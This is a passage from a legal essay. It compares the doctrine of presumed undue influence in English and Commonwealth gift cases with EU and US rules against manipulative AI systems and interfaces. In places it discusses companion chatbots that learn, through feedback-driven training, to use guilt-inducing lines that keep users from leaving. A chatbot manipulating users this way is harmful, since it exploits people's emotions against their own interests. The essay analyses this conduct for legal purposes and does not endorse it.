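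The trial judge decided against her. He thought the important moment was when she first learned of the sisterhood's rules, because she had understood them and had been able to consult her brother, a barrister. The Court of Appeal, which considered only two gifts of railway stock from 1874, looked instead at her situation when she made them. By then she needed Miss Skinner's consent to seek advice outside the sisterhood. When she had said she wanted to leave, Miss Skinner had told her she was bound for life.

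The judges found no excessive pressure and no sign that Miss Skinner had used the money for herself. Lord Justice Lindley thought that Miss Allcard had been influenced only by her training, her vows and the rules she had willingly accepted, but that she could not resist the pressure to give while she was a member. Nobody independent had told her that her promise to give everything away wasn't legally binding, so nobody could say what she would have done if she had known. Lord Justice Cotton said that the court intervenes in these cases for reasons of public policy, to prevent people from abusing such relationships, not because the recipient has done anything wrong.

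Miss Allcard still lost, because she had waited too long. She had been free of the sisterhood's influence for about six years before she asked for her property back, and a majority of the judges thought she had in effect confirmed the gifts. If she had sued in 1880, she would probably have recovered the stock despite Miss Skinner's good intentions.

### A neighbour, a sister and a temple

A more recent case, *Hammond v Osborn & Anor* (England and Wales Court of Appeal, 2002), involved much less control. Mr Pritler, a retired teacher in poor health, had given £297,005 to Mrs Osborn, a neighbour who cooked and shopped for him. The trial judge found that the gift was entirely his idea, that he had been thinking about it for nearly a year and that she was genuinely fond of him.

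The appeal judges set the gift aside anyway, because nobody had explained to Mr Pritler what it would mean for him. He didn't know how much he was giving away, which was nearly 92% of his savings and investments. Cashing in the investments also made him liable for about £49,700 in tax, and if he had lived, he would have had only about £27,300 in cash to pay it. Sir Martin Nourse said that it would make no difference even if Mrs Osborn's conduct had been unimpeachable.

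After Mr Pritler's death, the woman who had received his gift lied to his family's solicitors about his money, which the trial judge put down to fear of her husband. The court therefore didn't have to take the gift away from someone it thought had behaved perfectly.

Two years later, in *Niersmans v Pesticcio*, Maureen Niersmans tried to keep a house that her brother Bernard had given her. According to Estates Gazette's *Pesticcio v Huet and others*, she stressed that nobody had accused her of wrongdoing. Lord Justice Mummery replied that this rested on a misconception. A court may set a gift aside even if nobody could criticise what the recipient did. Bernard didn't have to prove that his sister had pressured him, or even that she had any actual influence over him in relation to the house.

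One could object that the judges in these cases suspected wrongdoing that couldn't be proved. Lindley said that courts had gone this far because undue influence often happens in circumstances that make proof impossible. In the leading modern case, *Royal Bank of Scotland v Etridge (No 2)* (2001), Lord Nicholls similarly said that trust together with a transaction that needs explaining is evidence that the recipient abused the influence. On this reading, the law presumes a guilty party, so the claimant doesn't have to prove there was one.

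That probably explains why courts started using the presumption, but it doesn't fit every case. Allen describes an Australian woman who gave her family home, worth $87,000, to the founders of a Hare Krishna community after reading scriptures about giving. The founders had tried to talk her out of it, telling her that the gift was too large and that she had misunderstood their teaching. The court found no exploitation or impropriety, but held that she had not acted fully voluntarily and that the gift resulted from undue influence. It is hard to see what hidden misconduct the judge could have been presuming.

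It would also be odd to say that they manipulated her. Any influence they exerted wasn't meant to get them a house, and they argued against her plan when they learned of it. Mr Pritler may not have been manipulated either, since he thought of the gift himself and Mrs Osborn had politely ignored his earlier offers. Undue influence therefore covers more than manipulation. The doctrine shows that we can object to how a decision came about without blaming anyone, but a court's finding of undue influence doesn't prove that there was manipulation without a culprit. Miss Allcard's case comes closer to that, because the rule that cut her off from advice helped to keep her obedient, and perhaps existed for that reason.

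### Impaired consent or exploitation

Legal scholars disagree about what justifies undoing these gifts. Peter Birks and Chin Nyuk Yin argued in the 1990s that undoing a gift is justified when the claimant depended on the recipient so heavily that her consent was impaired, even if the recipient did nothing wicked. Rick Bigwood replied that the justification is the recipient's exploitation of that dependence. Their dispute resembles the one between patient-side accounts of manipulation and accounts that require a manipulator.

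Lord Eldon's test in *Huguenin v Baseley* (1807) seems to support Birks and Chin. He said the question was not whether a woman knew what she was doing when she made a gift, but "how the intention was produced". The Hare Krishna case also supports them. But Lindley sounds much more like Bigwood. In a passage quoted at the time in The Spectator's *Enthusiasm and its responsibilities*, he said the law should save people from being "victimised by other people" rather than from their own folly.

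In *National Commercial Bank (Jamaica) Ltd v Hew & Ors* (2003), the Privy Council considered whether a bank had used undue influence on Stephen Hew, a customer to whom it had lent money. Lord Millett described undue influence as one of the grounds on which courts intervene when a defendant's conduct has been unconscionable. Someone had to have abused the customer's trust in the bank, as trust alone wasn't enough. The judges found that nobody had abused it.

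The principles stated in *Hew* and *Pesticcio* are difficult to reconcile, but the results make sense together. Maureen Niersmans had paid nothing for the house, so giving it back left her roughly where she had started. A lender, by contrast, has handed over its own money in reliance on the borrower's promise to repay it. It seems reasonable to require more before undoing a bargain than before undoing a gift, and an obvious requirement is evidence that the lender took unfair advantage.

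The harder question for Birks and Chin is why one person should lose anything because another person's consent was defective. Neyers (2004) raised this objection in *Undue Influence*, a message to an academic mailing list, asking why he should have to look out for someone else's interests if undue influence isn't some sort of wrong. He also distrusted the appeal to public policy, because the Court of Appeal hadn't said which policy it meant or why that policy should outweigh the need for certainty.

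If a bank customer mistypes an account number and sends you £500, you have done nothing wrong, but you normally can't keep the money because she didn't mean you to have it. The recipient of a gift from someone who couldn't decide freely is in a similar position, except that the giver did intend the gift at the time. Neyers is right that this difference needs a justification. The risk of abuse by people in positions of trust may supply one, since careful exploiters would benefit from a rule that let recipients keep any gift nobody could prove they had extracted.

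Lord Justice Bowen combined the two views in Miss Allcard's case. He said that the doctrine leaves the giver free to dispose of her property but puts a "fetter" on the recipient's conscience. Miss Skinner need not have done anything wrong to receive the stock, but she shouldn't have expected to keep it unless Miss Allcard had been free to take advice. This is probably the most defensible position, because it explains both why the gift must be returned even if the recipient is innocent and why she is the one who must return it.

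English judges haven't settled on either view. In *Naidoo v Barton* (2023), the High Court summarised the leading case in terms of "unacceptable conduct" and said that whoever alleges the wrong must prove it, but it also cited *Pesticcio* as good law.

### "Objective" and "effect" in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is meant to stop manipulative systems from reaching people at all, whereas courts apply undue influence to one relationship at a time, after the event. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair their ability to make an informed decision and lead them to decide something they otherwise wouldn't have. It must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.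 The ban has applied since February 2025.

The words "or the effect" suggest that the ban can apply even if nobody wanted the distortion, but "purposefully" suggests that some intent is required. One way to reconcile them is to require purpose for the technique but not for the distortion. Suppose a shop adds a countdown clock to hurry its customers, and some panic and take out loans they can't repay. The shop chose the clock to pressure them, even though it never wanted anyone to borrow money. On this reading, the ban could cover the companion chatbot in variant A, where a designer wrote the guilt line, but perhaps not in variant B, where training produced it.

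Recital 29, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says that the company need not have intended to cause significant harm. This does little to resolve the difficulty in B, which is that nobody intended even the technique. The lack of intent to harm doesn't set B apart from A, since the designer in A probably didn't intend any harm either.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, commented on an earlier draft that already contained both expressions. They proposed to look for purpose in the system's behaviour instead of its makers' minds. Following earlier work on machine intent, they suggested that a system aims at an outcome if

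- it could have acted differently,
- it can recognise when the outcome occurs,
- it predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and
- the outcome is to its advantage.

A chatbot that plans ahead could meet all four conditions. But the simpler chatbot that learned the guilt line as a habit over ten rounds of training may not predict anything when it uses the line, in which case the proposal would not cover it.

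Franklin and colleagues also want regulators to look for techniques that people are largely unaware of. They admit that this criterion can miss some manipulation, because guilt trips often work openly. A rule that required the influence to be hidden would not cover chatbots that manipulate people openly.

The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which don't bind the courts, interpret purpose more broadly. They accept that a system can use manipulative techniques even if nobody at the company intended it to. It might have learned them from many examples in its training data, or because they earned better feedback from people. This is very close to variant B, and to what happened when Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated users' ratings. If courts follow the guidelines, "purposefully" will describe how the technique functions, as "purpose" does in Klenk's later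 work, and a company won't escape the ban by showing that it meant well.

A chatbot's plea may also escape the Act because it does too little harm. One plea that De Freitas and colleagues tested kept people talking for only 26 seconds longer than a friendly goodbye did, which nobody would call significant harm. If the chatbot did this every night to someone who was losing sleep and withdrawing from her friends, the harm might be serious enough, but someone would still have to show that the pleas caused it. The Act therefore leaves out a good deal of manipulation that is objectionable but not very harmful.

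Franklin and colleagues raise a related problem about timing. A system could slowly change what someone wants for months without changing what she does. The harmful decision might come much later, when it would look like her own choice. The draft they discussed protected people's behaviour, and they wanted it to protect preferences as well. The final text also refers to behaviour and doesn't mention preferences.

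The Act does make one kind of case easier, because it covers the behaviour of "a group of persons" and so doesn't require a regulator to identify which customers a technique affected. In the case of the shopping site's misleading sentence about lost parcels, the regulator could use the site's own comparison of the two pages as evidence, although worthless insurance costing a euro or two might again fall short of significant harm.

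### Interfaces and misleading claims

Article 25 of another EU law, the Digital Services Act, forbids online platforms from designing, organising or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts or impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article doesn't include the word "purposefully" or require significant harm, and according to the preamble, such practices may distort decisions "either on purpose or in effect".

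This wording suits a page that became confusing through two years of small changes. A regulator could test the page's effect on people without reading anyone's messages. But the rule covers only online platforms, which make their users' content available to the public, so it may not apply to a private conversation with a chatbot. It also excludes practices that EU consumer or data protection law already covers.

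The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, treats a statement or practice as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decision. The Commission doesn't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead. If a ticket seller advertises €40 seats that cost €50 once a fee is added, it is no defence that the marketing team thought everyone knew about the fee.

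The American rule covers false impressions, so it deals better with trickery than with pressure. A user who knows that the chatbot doesn't sit alone in the dark isn't misled by the guilt line, but it may still make her uncomfortable enough to stay. The Commission can also act against *unfair* practices, but only if it shows substantial injury that consumers couldn't reasonably have avoided, which raises the problem of harm again.

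### Taking back a gift and imposing a fine

When a court sets a gift aside, the recipient loses only what she received, and the ruling doesn't have to reflect badly on her. The court didn't find Maureen Niersmans dishonest, for example. By contrast, a company that breaks the AI Act's ban on manipulative systems can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €1 billion could therefore have to pay €70 million, even if the manipulative feature had earned it almost nothing.

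The fine seems to do more than put things back as they were. It marks the company's conduct as wrong and is meant to make other companies more careful, so the company is held responsible even though no one has proved a motive. Negligence law would be a middle course, because liability would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable care.

In both the EU and the United States, a company's state of mind seems to matter more to the penalty than to whether the practice is allowed. Authorities setting a fine under the EU's AI Act must consider whether the company broke the law intentionally or through negligence. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can order a company to stop a deceptive practice without showing what anyone knew. But to obtain civil penalties in court for a violation of one of its trade rules, it must show that the company knew, or should have known, that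 the practice was forbidden.

This arrangement seems right. A regulator that finds the guilt line in variant B has good reason to order the company to remove it at once and refund any users who paid for the extra time. A heavy fine is harder to justify if the company tested its chatbot carefully and missed the line. That objection doesn't apply in variant D, where the operator found the line and left it in place for months.

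### Treating a machine's conduct as intended

Many legal rules do require intent, and lawmakers are unlikely to rewrite them all to cover chatbots. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), suggest that courts could treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes and attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. They neither claim that such systems have minds nor want to make them legal persons. In their view, intent in law has always been a tool for deciding who is bound, who is to blame and which risks deserve attention.

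In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, an American case from 1954, a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed an intention to sell. American statutes let software form contracts that no human has looked at, since the decision to deploy the software supplies the intention. Courts also convict companies of crimes, sometimes by adding together what several employees knew.

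Adding up knowledge in this way would help with the subscription service whose three teams each made cancelling a little harder. Each team knew about its own change, so a court could say that the company knew about all three and therefore knew how hard cancelling had become. The method would not work for the chatbot in B, because no employee knew even part of what it had learned. A court would instead have to find the intent in the chatbot's own conduct.

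Gervais and Nay think this is possible because courts already infer people's intentions from what they do. Someone who keeps pursuing the same result and changes tactics when something gets in the way probably means to achieve it. To test whether AI agents behave like this, they asked one to build a working server and then sabotaged its work with missing software, permission errors and corrupted files. A companion chatbot that tried one tactic after another to keep a user from leaving would show the same kind of persistence. One that printed a single guilt-inducing line and then let the user go would show much less, even if training had favoured the line because it induces guilt.

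When the question is compensation or the validity of a contract, attributing intent to a company seems a sensible way to stop it from escaping liability by blaming its software. The user can then bring a claim without having to find an engineer who meant to harm her. But people may forget that this intent is partly a legal construction. If a court says that a company "intended" to manipulate its users, newspapers will report this as a finding about the people who work there, some of whom may have done everything they reasonably could to prevent it.

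Article 25 and the doctrine of presumed undue influence avoid this problem because they don't mention intent. It would be simpler for lawmakers writing a new rule against manipulative systems to do the same and forbid certain kinds of influence, whoever or whatever produced them. Attributed intent is more useful where an existing rule, such as the one against fraud, requires a state of mind that nobody in the case may have had.
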